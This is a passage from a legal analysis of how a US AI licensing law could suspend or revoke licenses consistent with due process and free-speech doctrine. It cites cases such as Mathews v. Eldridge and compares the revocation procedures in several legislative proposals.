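Agencies can issue rules without public comment for "good cause". In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), a federal appeals court accepted this justification for a rule on revoking the certificates of pilots who posed a security risk, although the government had issued the rule more than a year after the September 11 attacks. Mark wants Congress to go further and exempt AI licensing from both public comment and White House review. This would help the agency keep up with the technology, but it could weaken the law's defense against a free-speech claim, because an agency that can change its criteria so quickly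 has nearly the discretion that troubled the judges in *Bernstein*. Congress could reduce the problem by listing the dangers in the statute and letting the agency change only the tests and thresholds.

### Hearings before and after a suspension

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property without due process of law, which normally means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. A company that has never had a license would struggle to claim this protection. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a professor on a one-year contract had no right to a hearing when his university did not renew it, because he had only hoped to stay. An applicant for an AI license likewise has only a hope of approval, even if it has spent heavily on its model.

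A license holder is in a stronger legal position than an applicant. Georgia used to suspend the licenses of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they put up money to cover possible damages. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that the state first had to hold a hearing on whether the driver might be at fault. Mark suggests that Congress give AI licenses a fixed term, so that developers would not acquire an indefinite right to them. The Administrative Procedure Act would limit the effect of a fixed term, because it keeps an existing license in force until the agency decides a timely renewal application.

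Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much process is due by weighing three things: the importance of what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far better procedures would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the burden of those procedures.

If tests suggested that a licensed model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, a court would very likely let the agency suspend the license immediately and hold the hearing soon afterward. The company could lose a great deal of revenue during the suspension, and the tests may be wrong. Hearing from the company first might reveal that it had already blocked the dangerous answers, or that the testers had used a version it never sold, but a week's delay could let someone obtain the instructions.

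For more than a century, the Supreme Court has allowed officials to act first and hold a hearing afterward in some cases. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), it let officials seize food they considered unfit to eat before any hearing. In *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979), it let Massachusetts suspend the license of a driver who refused a breath test. The refusal was easy to verify, which made mistakes less likely. An AI law could similarly allow immediate suspension when a developer refuses to hand over a model for testing.

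Urgency would not justify permanently revoking a license without a hearing, because the government has time to hold one once the model is off the market. If the license holder has only been careless with its paperwork or security, the agency should normally hold the hearing before any suspension.

A hearing inside the agency can satisfy due process, but *Freedman* requires review by a court. Under the FRONTIER Act's provisional orders, the hearing inside the Commerce Department might well come soon enough to satisfy due process in an emergency. If a court decided that outputs were speech, however, it might find 45 days without judicial review too long.

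A company could also sue if it believed the regulator had favored its rivals. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a woman in exchange for a water connection, but had asked her neighbors for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue over unequal treatment, even though she belonged to no disfavored group. Mark thinks such a claim would rarely succeed against an AI regulator, but he still advises officials to document each developer's failures in case they refuse one company more often than its rivals.

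### A revocation clause that could survive

The clause most likely to survive a court challenge would let officials suspend a license immediately for a short list of serious dangers, then require them to justify the suspension to a judge within days. Several proposals contain parts of such a clause, including some that would not create a license.

| Feature | Proposals that have it |
|---|---|
| Short list of dangers | The Romney group's 2024 bill, for weapons and cyber threats; the FRONTIER Act, for catastrophic risks |
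| Deadline for officials | The Romney group's bill, 90 days to finish a review; the FRONTIER Act, 45 days for a provisional order |
| Prompt review by a judge | ARI's plan, which makes the government go to court within 72 hours |
| Chance to respond | The Graham-Warren bill, before revocation; the FRONTIER Act, before an order or promptly after it |
| Stated conditions for ending an order | The FRONTIER Act |

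ARI's plan fits *Freedman* best, because the government has to start the case and prove the danger. The Graham-Warren bill gives a company ample chance to defend itself, but only because revocation takes so long. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft allows fast emergency suspension but gives officials far more discretion. The two Senate frameworks and the Sanders-Casar summary don't set out a revocation procedure, so a court could not yet judge one.
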